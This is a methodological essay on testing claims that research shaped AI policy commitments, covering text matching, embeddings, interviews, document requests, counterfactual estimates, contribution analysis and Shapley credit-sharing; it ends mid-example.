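Text comparison works best on model bills, which interest groups write for legislators to copy. DSSG's tool searches more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation. For each bill, it uses a fast search to find the 100 most similar documents and aligns only those. DSSG found decent matches only at scores above 100, which require at least 50 matching words. A higher cutoff would give fewer false matches but miss more genuine ones.

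DSSG examined a 2015 Wisconsin bill to ban most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy. The bill's best match was a 2012 Louisiana bill, and the matching passages differed in little more than spelling and the formatting of numbers. So much identical text can't be a coincidence, but Wisconsin's legislators may have copied the Louisiana bill, or both states may have used a model bill that was never published. DSSG warns that its tool can't find model bills that aren't public. It also misses bills rewritten to avoid detection and treats synonyms as mismatches.

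*Text as Policy* (2020) tested whether text reuse measures policy similarity across 500,000 state bills. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies, when a legislators' association had classified them as covering the same policy, and when they came from states that other evidence suggested were copying each other's policies. These tests show that the measure works on average, but an influence claim depends on a single pair of texts. The study also found more similarity across states among Republican legislators' bills than among Democrats' bills. Republicans may copy one another more, or they may more often copy the same interest groups.

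### Why short pledges defeat the method

The AI commitments are much harder to match to research papers than state laws are, because they are shorter. A forty-word pledge has about 240 characters, so one copied exactly from a research paper would score about 480 under the rules of Wilkerson and colleagues, less than half their threshold. It would score 80 under DSSG's rules, also too low. Smith and colleagues designed their method for passages of about 100 words or more.

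Exact copying is also unlikely in a negotiated text, because each company can ask for changes before it signs. A distinctive phrase from a research paper is an obvious thing to change if it sounds too strict or comes from a critic.

*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) measured how well the alignment method finds short, paraphrased passages, using Augustine's quotations from the Latin Bible. By default, the program Passim looks for runs of 25 identical words. Its matches were highly reliable, but it missed most of the quotations because few paraphrased verses contain such a run. Looking for runs of five words improved the results sharply, though methods that compare meaning still did much better.

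Searching for shorter runs of matching words also picks up stock phrases. Smith and colleagues give the example of "in the final analysis it", a five-word run that two unrelated authors could easily both write. Wilkerson and colleagues could recognise stock phrases because they had thousands of bills in which to count them. An assessor of the AI commitments could similarly collect the AI policy documents published before each pledge and count how many contain the shared phrase. If 60 of 300 earlier documents contain it, the match is almost no evidence of influence, but if only one research paper does, the assessor should investigate how the phrase got into the pledge.

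### Searching by meaning

Embeddings can find paraphrases that alignment misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a passage, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96, compared with 1 for identical lists.

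In *Matching Meaning at Scale*, Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on the influence of the philosopher John Locke. They searched more than 32 million eighteenth-century pages for matches to 20 passages from an abridgement of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Five experts classified samples of the results. Their categories included paraphrases, which keep a clear link to the original sentence; meaning matches, which respond to its idea in other words; and topical matches, which only discuss the same subject.

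The search recovered 95.5% of the matches that an alignment program had found. It also found about ten times as many paraphrases and matches in meaning as the older method. The highest-ranked results were mostly good, and for 15 of the 20 passages the experts found no complete failures among the top five. But the search still favoured passages that shared vocabulary with Locke, so it probably missed some that expressed his ideas in different words.

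No single similarity threshold would work for every passage, because a score that indicated a paraphrase of one passage could indicate only a shared topic for another. Wu and colleagues also treat paraphrases and matches in meaning as evidence that an author was responding to Locke, but an eighteenth-century author could have taken the same idea from someone else. This problem is worse in AI policy, where many organisations publish similar proposals within months of each other.

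Researchers can also set stricter conditions for a match. *More of the same?* (2026), which examines whether scientific papers are losing originality, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 and at least six shared terms. To find similarity beyond copied text, it excludes pairs that share a run of five words or an author. Assessors of policy influence should keep pairs that share an author, because an analyst who has moved from an institute to a ministry may well reuse her own ideas.

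Two texts can have similar embeddings and still disagree. *Policy Central* (2026) searched American police policies for contradictions and found that two rules setting different minimums, 20 hours and 16 hours, were each other's closest match. A research paper that says companies must stop training above a risk threshold could likewise be the closest match to a pledge that only asks them to consider stopping. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compared 91 model policies on AI with a list of 31 features and warned that its scores measured whether a topic was present, not legal force.

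### Language models as judges

A language model can also classify how two passages are related. *DOCKET* (2026) used one to study public comments on proposed American regulations. The model received 1,000 sets of texts, each with a comment, the proposed provision and the final provision. It had to determine whether the final provision had adopted phrasing from the comment that was absent from the proposal.

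| Relation of the final rule to the comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Adopts specific phrasing from the comment | 13.8% |
| Addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic, with no evidence of influence | 35.0% |
| Rejects the suggestion | 35.4% |

A human annotator confirmed that 80% of the cases labelled in the first row used language taken from the comment, or 86% with close paraphrases included. At the 80% rate, about 110 of the 138 cases would be genuine. Adoption was more common in newly added provisions (26.0%) than in modified ones (10.8%).

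*DOCKET* applies the remedy that Wilkerson and colleagues recommended. A commenter can't have taken a phrase from the proposal if the proposal didn't contain it, which rules out the most obvious form of reversed influence. The phrase could still have come from another comment. More than a third of the comments concerned suggestions that the agency rejected, so searching only for similar topics would have returned many comments that failed to persuade it. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI commitments because they have no published drafts.

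### Why shared meaning is weaker evidence

There are many ways to word a promise of outside testing, so two people working separately are unlikely to choose the same twenty words. They could easily both suggest outside testing, though, because there are far fewer sensible ways to check whether an AI system is dangerous. In Befani's example, matching text multiplied the odds of influence by ten, while broad agreement less than doubled them. Embeddings can find more of this broad agreement, but the agreement is no less likely to have arisen independently.

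Searching a large collection makes coincidental matches more likely. If each unrelated document has a 1% chance of appearing to match a provision, a search of 500 will produce about five false matches, and almost certainly at least one. An embedding search also ranks the documents it is given, so it always returns a closest match, even if none of them had any influence. An institute that searches only its own publications will therefore always find one it can present as an influence on the provision.

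An assessor should search everything relevant that appeared before the policy, including government papers and the companies' own rules, and report where the institute's paper ranks in similarity to the policy. If twenty earlier documents are just as similar, the resemblance is hardly evidence of influence. If the paper is the closest match, the assessor should read it beside the provision and look for shared details that the problem did not require, such as an unusual exception, an arbitrary number or the same items in the same order.

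## Interviewing those who took part and obtaining unpublished drafts

When a research paper and a policy share an unusual detail, the people who negotiated the policy may be able to say how it got there. Interviews are often the only way to learn about undocumented conversations. But many participants have an interest in how the story is told, and even honest ones misremember. An assessor should plan the interviews carefully and look for records that could contradict them.

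### Whom to interview, and in what order

For a negotiated pledge, the main witnesses are the officials who drafted it, the company staff who negotiated it, the research organisation's staff, and people whose proposals lost. Assessors easily forget the last group, but someone who argued for licensing in 2023 may know who else was pressing officials and has little reason to exaggerate a rival institute's influence.

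The assessor can start by asking the research organisation only for a written claim that states which provision it claims to have influenced, through which document, and who received that document and when. The assessor should interview the drafters next, before they hear the organisation's version. The officials who kept the working text are probably better witnesses than the ministers or advisers who announced it. Company negotiators can then explain what they struck out, and those on the losing side can add what the others omitted. The assessor should finish by putting any contradictions to the organisation.

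Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns against relying on whoever is easiest to reach. In Brussels these are usually European Commission officials, who may have a stake in one version of events. In AI policy they may be former officials who now work at research institutes. Similarly, if each interviewee suggests the next, a chain that begins with the research organisation will mostly reach people friendly to it. Starting separate chains from a company and from a critic reduces this bias.

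### Questions that don't suggest the answer

Evaluators of advocacy campaigns can avoid leading questions by using the "bellwether" interviews described in Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*. They interview influential people who follow many policy issues, at least half of whom should have no special connection to the policy being studied. The interviewees learn the general subject beforehand but not the specific policy. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes an evaluation of a Californian preschool campaign in which interviewees knew only that they would discuss education policy for children. If they raised preschool unprompted, the campaign had probably reached them.

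The bellwether method measures whether a subject is on the agenda, so it can't show who shaped a provision. Its main precaution still works for influence claims. Negotiators have to know that the interview concerns the AI commitments, but they don't have to know which organisation the assessor is investigating. A workable order of questions is:

1. How did this text come about, starting with the first version you saw? (The assessor names no organisation until the respondent has finished.)
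2. What did this provision say at first, and when did it change?
3. What other texts did you have on your desk or screen while you worked on it?
4. Who wanted the provision stronger or weaker, and who proposed something else?
5. Which of these papers do you remember using? (The list includes the organisation's paper, several rivals, and one paper that nobody could have seen in time.)
6. How do you know? Did you see it happen, did somebody tell you, or are you inferring it?
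7. Is there a draft, email or calendar entry that shows this, and may I see it?
8. What would change your mind, and who would disagree with you?

The paper that appeared too late for the drafters to use gives a rough check on how often they falsely remember using a paper. If three of ten drafters remember using it, the false positive rate for "I remember using that paper" is about 0.30. The likelihood ratio for such a statement is then at most about 3.3, even if everyone who used the real paper remembers it. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but even one false memory should make the assessor cautious.

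Asking respondents what would change their minds often produces a way to test their claims. An official might say, "If the provision was already in the May draft, I'm wrong about where it came from." That answer gives the assessor a hoop test and shows which document to request. A respondent who says nothing could change their mind is probably expressing loyalty or a general impression.

Readers can judge interview evidence only if the assessor explains how it was collected, and academic practice is a poor model. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined 145 articles published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023. About 26% didn't give the number of interviews, 71% didn't explain how the researchers had recruited interviewees, and only 10% reported the questions. An assessor can protect identities and still publish the questions, the number of refusals, each respondent's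 role, and how many had ties to the organisation.

### What respondents get wrong

In June 1973 John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, described dozens of meetings to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary. His account was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Nixon had been taping conversations in his office, which left an unusually good record for checking Dean's memory. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981), a famous study of memory, compared his testimony about two of those conversations with the transcripts.

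Dean had testified that one meeting, nine months earlier, began with Nixon praising his work on the case. Nixon didn't say that at the start, though he offered some praise later. Dean also remembered warning that the matter might unravel, but in the transcript he predicts that nothing will "come crashing down" by election day. Neisser found that Dean remembered his own role as more central than it was. Dean remembered even the gist of conversations poorly, unless he had rehearsed it in advance or heard it repeated often. But he was right that there had been a cover-up and about who took part.

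One witness can't provide a general error rate, but the pattern matters for influence claims. An official who says that researchers kept recommending outside testing is summarising many occasions and is probably right, but one who says that a particular researcher persuaded her at a particular meeting is making the kind of statement Dean got wrong. Influence claims often depend on statements of that second kind. By December 2026 the White House pledge was more than three years old, over four times the interval in Dean's case.

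Dean had prepared by going through newspaper clippings and recalling what he was doing at the time of each story. An assessor can give respondents a similar list of dated events, leaving out anything the research organisation published. This may help them put events in order, though Dean still made mistakes.

Early interviews are a better remedy. While evaluating a campaign for immigration reform in 2006, Innovation Network, an American evaluation group, developed a debriefing to be held with campaigners soon after a policy window. Its staff had monitored meetings and read hundreds of emails but still lacked accounts of the campaigners' dealings with policymakers, according to the Harvard Family Research Project. Evaluators of future AI summits could arrange such interviews before the summit starts.

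Courtesy also distorts testimony. *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (Rich 2004) opens with two tributes. President Johnson told the Brookings Institution in 1966 that if it did not exist, somebody would have to create it. Newt Gingrich said in 1994 that the Heritage Foundation had had a tremendous impact "literally across the planet", and Heritage printed this in its annual report. Neither man named a provision that would have been different without the think tank he praised. Coffman and Reed describe a scale on which advocates rate how sure they are of a policymaker's views. The lowest level covers cases such as a policymaker who feels pressure to be positive in a small meeting and says she loves an issue. An official's thanks to a research institute deserve the same rating.

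In interviews, lobby groups claim impact to gain credit, while decision-makers deny outside influence to conceal it. But Dür notes that a group may also play down its influence to avoid provoking opponents, and that its rivals may exaggerate it to create a backlash.

An official's admission of outside help is usually stronger evidence than a denial. If officials deny such help 60% of the time when they had it and 90% when they didn't, a denial multiplies the odds of influence by 0.67, whereas an admission multiplies them by 4. These figures are invented, and they don't apply to an official who gains by associating the policy with a respected institute. An admission from that official would be much weaker evidence.

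Respondents also tend to credit organisations they know. *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2021) surveyed organisations involved in climate policy in six EU countries. An organisation's network ties and institutional roles predicted its reputation for influence better than advocacy tactics such as lobbying or media campaigns. The paper also cites Heaney's study of American health policy, in which interest groups considered another group influential if they communicated with it, worked on the same issues or belonged to the same coalition.

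These studies don't measure error directly, because contacts may bring real influence. But they suggest that a former colleague or co-author would name the organisation more readily than a stranger would, regardless of its actual effect on the provision. The assessor should ask every respondent about past employment, funding and joint work with the organisation. If several respondents with such ties give the same account, it is safer to count their statements as one piece of evidence.

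### Three ways to measure influence

Dür compares three approaches used in research on lobbying: process tracing, asking people who was influential (attributed influence), and measuring how close the outcome came to what each group wanted (preference attainment).

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Can weigh rival explanations in detail | Missing records can look like missing influence | Too little influence |
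| Attributed influence | Simple, and covers every route to influence | Measures perceptions | Either direction |
| Preference attainment | Can detect influence that nobody observed | Struggles to separate influence from coincidence | Too much influence |

Dür suggests that combining process tracing with preference attainment may correct their opposite biases. But the biases needn't be the same size, so averaging the results may not give the right answer. If an organisation got what it wanted and no record shows how, it may have had hidden influence or been lucky. More evidence of the same kind won't show which of these happened, but an early draft might.

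### Comparing the organisation's view with others'

Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren combined attributed influence with process tracing in their EAR instrument. E is ego-perception, the organisation's view of its own influence, and A is alter-perception, other key players' view of that influence. R is the researcher's analysis, in which the researcher checks both views against evidence from the policy process.

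An assessor studying a pledge should ask everyone about the same provision and the same kind of influence. Otherwise the organisation may describe its influence on the agenda while officials deny that it influenced the wording, and both may be right. The assessor should also check at least whether the research reached the drafters, whether the provision changed afterwards, and whether it changed in the direction the organisation wanted.

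Asking other players about an organisation's influence does not provide a neutral check on its own account. In a study of EU trade policy, Dür and Dirk De Bièvre found that non-governmental organisations complained that they had little influence and business had a lot, while business lobbyists said the opposite. If each side rates itself 2 out of 10 and the other 8, averaging the ratings gives both a score of 5, which neither side believes.

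Other players may also have learned about the influence from the organisation itself. After an institute has publicised a success for two years, people who never saw the negotiations will repeat the claim. Asking how they know usually reveals this. Dür points out that combining methods leaves open what to do when their results conflict. If dated documents exist, they should normally outweigh both sets of opinions. If none exist, the assessor should report the disagreement rather than a compromise score.

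### Reputation surveys

Rich asked congressional staff and journalists to assess American think tanks. He reports scores for influence, credibility and ideology in 1997 and for influence in 1993, and breaks down the influence results by type of respondent. He was right to separate influence from credibility, because officials may consider an organisation powerful without believing its research. Rich concludes from this survey, case studies and 135 in-depth interviews that many think tanks' known ideologies and aggressive pursuit of a high profile have undermined experts' credibility with public officials.

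A reputation score is an average over many subjects and years, so an institute's score doesn't show whether it had a part in a particular provision. The score may also reflect an organisation's position more than its achievements. In *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation*, Ingold and Leifeld (2016) studied five policy networks and linked a reputation for influence to sitting on more policy committees and collaborating with other participants.

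Surveys about types of advocacy are even less specific. In the Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019), 81% of congressional staff rated think tank reports as effective, close to the 83% for personal visits to Washington. But even the lowest-rated of the 13 techniques, social media posts, got 57%, so respondents used "effective" loosely. According to Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019), the survey had 173 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even with a random sample. The result shows that staff think well of think tank reports, but it can't be used as the prior probability that a given report changed a given policy.

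### Measuring who got what they wanted

Preference attainment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who was influential. Schneider and Baltz applied it to 15 European Commission proposals in four countries, comparing each interest group's ideal outcome with the lead ministry's initial position and the final national position:

influence = |ideal − initial position| − |ideal − final position|

Suppose an assessor rates the strictness of a testing promise from 0 to 10. The government's opening draft scores 3 and the final text scores 5. A research body that wanted 8 gets |8 − 3| − |8 − 5| = 2. A company that wanted 5 also gets 2, since |5 − 3| − |5 − 5| = 2. The formula can't show which of them caused the change, or whether either did. A second company, which wanted 1, gets −2, although it may have persuaded officials to come down from 8 during the negotiations.

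Some researchers expect such errors to cancel out over many cases, but here there are only two texts to assess. The method also doesn't measure how much each demand mattered. As Dür notes, a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may have won all those it cared about. The assessor should establish the organisation's priorities from documents written before the outcome, because afterwards the organisation may decide that it cared most about the demands it won.

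In paired comparisons, a related method by Verschuren and Arts, the assessor compares every participant with every other. In each pair, the participant whose position was closer to the final decision gets 1 point, or each gets half a point if they tie. (The formula in Dür's article gives the point to the one farther away, which must be a misprint.) The assessor then credits a participant with influence only if nothing else, such as an alliance with someone more powerful, better explains its success.

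Comparing n participants in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the 16 companies and two host governments at Seoul would require 153. The method also disadvantages anyone with an extreme position, even if they moved the outcome a long way. Dür thinks this may explain why the United States scored substantially below the EU and Japan when Verschuren and Arts applied the method to the 1992 climate convention. A research body that asks for far more than companies will accept would face the same disadvantage.

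### Drafts, emails and information requests

Drafts are the most useful documents because they show when each change was made. If "testing" in one version becomes "independent testing" in the next, the assessor can ask who contacted the drafters between the two dates. If the word "independent" was already in the earlier version, and the research had not yet reached anyone involved, the claim that the research supplied the word fails a hoop test. Tracked changes and covering emails may also show who made the change and why.

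Consultation responses show what organisations wanted before they knew the outcome. For example, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set a deadline of 12 June 2023 for comments on AI accountability, less than six weeks before the White House pledge. The responses also show which rivals made the same proposal.

Freedom-of-information laws may give access to internal records. In the UK, anyone can make a request, and a department must normally reply within 20 working days. It can withhold material about policy formulation or international relations if it judges that the public interest favours secrecy. It can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, so a request for every version of one text between two dates is more likely to succeed than a request for everything about AI safety.

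In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's immediate staff. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request the Biden White House's records from January 2030, five years after the administration ended, though some restrictions last longer. Agencies such as NIST may hold copies of drafts in the meantime, but they can withhold records of internal deliberation. A refusal is not evidence for or against influence. Even a heavily redacted release may be useful if it shows dates, senders and attachment names.

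These laws don't apply to companies or independent institutes, which would have to share their records voluntarily. The assessor should ask the research organisation for all its correspondence with the relevant officials over a fixed period, since it would otherwise tend to offer its best examples first.

### Access and use

Meetings, secondments, co-authored papers and staff moves are easier to document than changes to a text, so influence claims often rely on them. They are evidence of access, meaning that the research could have reached someone with power over the policy, but they don't show that this person used it.

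In her study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, which Dür cites as a prominent example of process tracing, Maria Green Cowles argued that this business group had helped to get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the presence of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its activities. All of this would strengthen the claim, but much of it could also have occurred if governments already wanted a single market and welcomed business allies.

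Suppose every organisation that influenced a provision had access to the drafters, and so did 60% of those that didn't influence it. Evidence of access then has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raises the probability of influence from 0.50 to about 0.63. Access is therefore a hoop test, in which failing rules out influence but passing only modestly supports it.

A secondment places a researcher temporarily inside a government department or company. It is better evidence of influence if she worked in the unit that drafted the text while it was being drafted. But departments may choose people who already agree with them, and a secondee may spend months on something else. Even if she wrote the provision, the assessor has to ask whether she took it from her institute's research or from her new colleagues.

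Co-authorship with a company employee shows that at least one person at the company knew of the idea. That person may have brought the idea to the paper, in which case the influence ran from the company to the research. The assessor should ask who wrote the relevant passage and whether the employee passed the idea on to the company's negotiators.

When staff moves are used as evidence of influence, their dates matter most. Rich describes how Brookings helped design and establish the Congressional Budget Office, whose first director was the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin. Her appointment came too late to explain why Congress created the office. Evidence that Brookings influenced that decision has to come from the earlier design work, such as a proposal Congress received before it finalised the law.

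## Estimating what would have happened without the research

Drafts, emails and interviews can show that officials used a piece of research, but they seldom show that the policy would have been different without it. People call both "influence", but it can be certain that officials used the research even when it made no difference to the policy.

Suppose institutes A and B each send an official the same proposal for outside testing. She opens A's paper first, copies a paragraph into the draft pledge and never opens B's. A can prove with an email and matching text that she used its research, but without A's paper she would have copied B's, and the pledge would have contained the same promise.

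Stronger evidence that the official used A's paper doesn't show whether the promise depended on it. Suppose B's paper could have supplied the same promise. The email showing that the official used A's paper is equally likely whether or not the official also had B's, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. An assessor could be 99% sure that the promise came from A's paper and still give only a 10% chance that it depended on that paper. Judging dependence requires different evidence, such as the other papers the official had received.

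Several unreliable substitutes can together replace a paper almost as well as one reliable substitute. If three other institutes had similar papers, and each had an independent 50% chance of getting the promise adopted, the chance that all three would have failed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A's paper then raised the probability of the promise from 87.5% to 100%.

On Think Tanks lists other ways in which a think tank's success might have happened anyway. The policy-maker may have already decided and cited the study afterwards, or the same change may have happened later without it. The website also cites John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who compared claims of policy influence to those of several men who each said he was the father of a celebrity's baby, and observed that public policy has no equivalent of a DNA test. Attributing influence is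 harder than this comparison suggests, because several organisations can contribute to the same policy, while only one of the men could have been the father.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Researchers can't rerun a summit without a particular paper to see what would have changed, but they can run experiments across many local governments. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

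In the first, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and the researchers then showed many of them the result of a real evaluation. On average, these officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

The second experiment measured what municipalities did. It involved 1,818 mayors at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The other 937 got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

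In the uninvited group, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, rather than attendees with everyone else. The difference was about 4 points, and they ascribed all of it to the mayors who attended. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21.

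The results show how often research can appear to have succeeded without making a difference. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the uninvited group, about 42 in every 100 of their municipalities were sending reminders by the time of the survey, but about 32 would have done so anyway. The session therefore made the difference in only about a quarter of the apparent successes, even though all 42 mayors could truthfully say that they had heard the research and that their municipality was doing what it recommended. Checking dates would identify the municipalities that started before the convention, but not those that started later for their own reasons.

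Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked equally well. They chose a cheap and uncontroversial measure, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. They warn that mayors might react differently to findings from a think tank. A similar briefing would probably have had less effect on the AI commitments, because officials needed the companies' consent. But research institutes often spend months in contact with officials, which may achieve more than a 45-minute session at a convention.

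### What American cities did with their own trials

Governments don't always act on research, even when they helped to produce it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a new or reworded message to residents, such as a letter asking them to pay an overdue bill. City staff had helped to design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began.

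The researchers later asked every department involved whether it had used a tested version since the trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

| Type of trial | Number of trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Best version had no effect or a negative one | 16 | 25% |
| Best version had a positive effect that was not statistically significant | 24 | 25% |
| Best version had a positive and statistically significant effect | 33 | 30% |
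| Message was new | 52 | 12% |
| Message changed one the city already sent | 21 | 67% |

The trial's result hardly affected whether a city adopted the message, although with so few trials a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Whether the city already sent such a message mattered far more, which DellaVigna and colleagues attribute mainly to organisational inertia. Rewording an existing letter takes little effort, but someone has to keep sending a new one. After 46 of the 52 trials of new messages, the city sent nothing. Evidence seemed to matter more when the city already sent a message. In the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted the tested version after 90% of the trials with significant results and 45% of the others.

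This study had no control group of cities that never learned their results, so it doesn't measure the influence of research as the Brazilian experiment does. However, cities adopted unsuccessful letters almost as often as successful ones, so a city that adopted a letter after a successful trial may not have done so because of the result. Working with the behavioural scientists probably changed what these cities sent, but the findings may have had little further effect.

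### Choosing a prior

Before anyone knows whether a government will adopt a policy, the Brazilian experiment suggests a probability of about 0.10 that a briefing will cause it to. The American study gives a ceiling of 0.27, because the trials can't have caused more adoptions than occurred. DellaVigna and colleagues also collected adoption rates from other research, including two studies of many policies. The rate was 24% for 41 development projects funded by the American aid agency USAID, where adoption meant reaching over a million people, and 54% for 633 policy experiments in China, where it meant becoming national policy. These rates are also ceilings, because some of the policies would have spread without the experiments.

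But influence claims concern provisions that have already been adopted, so the better guide is the share of adopted policies that depended on the research, which was about a quarter in Brazil. For the claim that a provision would have been absent without a particular paper, a prior of 0.25 is easier to defend than the 0.5 in Befani's examples. It is still a guess based on one inexpensive policy in one country. It also assumes that the research reached the decision-maker, so an assessor who starts from 0.25 shouldn't raise that figure because of evidence that it did.

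The American results also suggest that the prior should depend on what the research supposedly changed. The prior should be higher for a claim that research strengthened a promise already in the draft than for a claim that it added the promise. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same pattern, with a larger effect on municipalities that already sent letters. However, a different model fitted the data about as well.

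### Comparisons for a single event

An assessor of a single pledge can't run a randomised experiment but can make rougher comparisons, such as with governments that faced similar pressures but had no contact with the research body. If those governments adopted the same provision, it probably didn't depend on the research. But researchers tend to approach governments that are already receptive, which makes their influence look larger than it is. Governments also copy one another, which can make that influence look smaller, because the research may have reached the comparison government indirectly. The two AI commitments are a poor comparison because the Seoul text built on the American one.

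An assessor can also compare the institute's proposals with others. Suppose an institute recommended 20 measures before a negotiation and the final text included 8 of them, or 40%. Of 30 other measures under discussion, the text included 9, or 30%. If the institute's proposals would otherwise have done as well as the rest, 6 of the 8 would have been included anyway. Even the other 2 may not be due to the institute, which may have preferred proposals that were already popular. The assessor should take both lists from documents written before the outcome, and should include the institute's failures.

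Timing is often the most useful comparison, because the alternative to a provision is frequently the same provision later. The assessor can ask how soon someone else would have made the same proposal. Dated drafts from other organisations are the best evidence, and the gaps between similar proposals give a rough rate. If a comparable proposal appeared at random about once every two months, the chance that none would appear in a given number of months is:

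e^(−months ÷ 2)

If other organisations produce a similar proposal once every two months on average, the chance that none would have done so in the eleven weeks between the White House meeting with AI companies in May 2023 and the July pledge is 0.28. For a summit that everyone knew about six months ahead, the chance is 0.05. The two-month figure is invented, but whatever the rate, an institute is easier to replace when others have longer to prepare. The calculation also assumes that officials would have noticed the later proposal and liked it equally, so it may overstate how easily the institute could be replaced.

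A short delay can matter if it means missing a deadline. A proposal that arrived a week too late for Seoul would have had to wait about nine months for the next summit, in Paris. If the institute's research prevented that delay, it could claim to have brought the provision forward by about nine months. That is more modest than claiming to have created the provision, and usually more believable.

Assessors can also ask officials what they would have written without the paper. Even an honest official can only speculate, but her answer is stronger evidence if she can produce the text she would have used instead.

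### Contribution analysis

Many evaluators have stopped trying to estimate the difference an intervention made. The best-known alternative is contribution analysis, which John Mayne introduced in 1999. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that Mayne at first accepted that counterfactual designs were better at establishing causes. He later thought that nobody could isolate a programme from its surroundings in complex settings, and wrote in 2011 that his method did not involve a counterfactual argument.

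The method is built around a theory of change, which describes the steps from an activity to an outcome and the assumptions behind each step. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Define the causal question and the contribution one could reasonably expect.
2. Write the theory of change, including risks and outside factors.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each step.
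4. Write a first version of the contribution story and find its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the previous step if the evidence is still weak.

The evaluator may infer a contribution if the theory was plausible, the activities took place as planned, and the evidence confirms the expected steps and assumptions. The evaluator must also have either shown that other influences mattered little or included them in the explanation.

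Befani and Mayne describe an imaginary programme that trained teachers to support girls' education. The girls' test scores rose, but a local garment factory had closed in the meantime, which gave many of them more time to study. One part of the new teaching worked only because the girls had that time. The training and the closure therefore belonged to one "causal package", and dividing the result between them would be futile. A research paper and the official who championed it can form a package in the same way.

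In this approach, a programme makes a difference if it was an essential part of a package that was enough to produce the outcome, even if another package might have produced the same outcome. In the example of the two institutes, A's paper and the official were together enough to produce the pledge, and A's paper was an essential part of that package. An evaluator who follows every step correctly can therefore report that A "made a difference", although B's paper and the same official would have produced an identical pledge.

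Critics have long objected that contribution analysis doesn't establish how much each influence mattered. Lemire (2010), in *Contribution Analysis*, found that it identifies outside factors well but doesn't adequately account for how much influence they had. This is a serious weakness for claims of policy influence, because an evaluator who finds a strong rival explanation can add it to the package of causes and keep the original conclusion. An institute whose paper supplied one adjective could be counted as a contributor alongside the company that proposed the whole provision.

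Mayne's later work partly answers the criticism. He and Befani added the hoop and smoking-gun tests from process tracing to contribution analysis because it didn't specify what evidence to look for or how to judge it. They would test the programme and each outside factor separately, then ask whether the complete story was the best explanation. They admit that evaluators often can't test every plausible factor. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne argued that a robust theory of change protects against bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to the claim. This would exclude the weakest influence claims, which rest on little more than an official's thanks, but it wouldn't exclude A's claim.

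Mayne also worked with Giel Ton and others on "contribution scores", which rank the importance of different causes. Nielsen and Lemire report that people who commission evaluations kept asking how much a programme had contributed, and call for quality standards. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* also notes uncertainty about what kinds of claims the method supports and how to judge its quality. A sensible minimum for an influence claim would be to add what would probably have replaced the research, and how soon.

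### Sharing credit among several causes

Funders who support several organisations often want to divide the credit for a policy. The simplest rule credits each actor with the value that would have been lost without it. These amounts can add up to more than the policy's total value, or to zero, as in the two-institute cases at the start.

The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, and give each one whatever its arrival adds. Then average over every possible order. For n actors, the formula is:

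credit of actor i = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of actors in group S, and v is the value of what a group would have achieved alone. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which the members of S, and no one else, come before i.

Suppose a provision needs an official to champion it and a proposal from either institute A or institute B. The official and the two institutes can join in six orders.

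| Order of joining | Who completes the provision |
|---|---|
| A, B, official | Official |
| B, A, official | Official |
| A, official, B | Official |
| B, official, A | Official |
| Official, A, B | A |
| Official, B, A | B |

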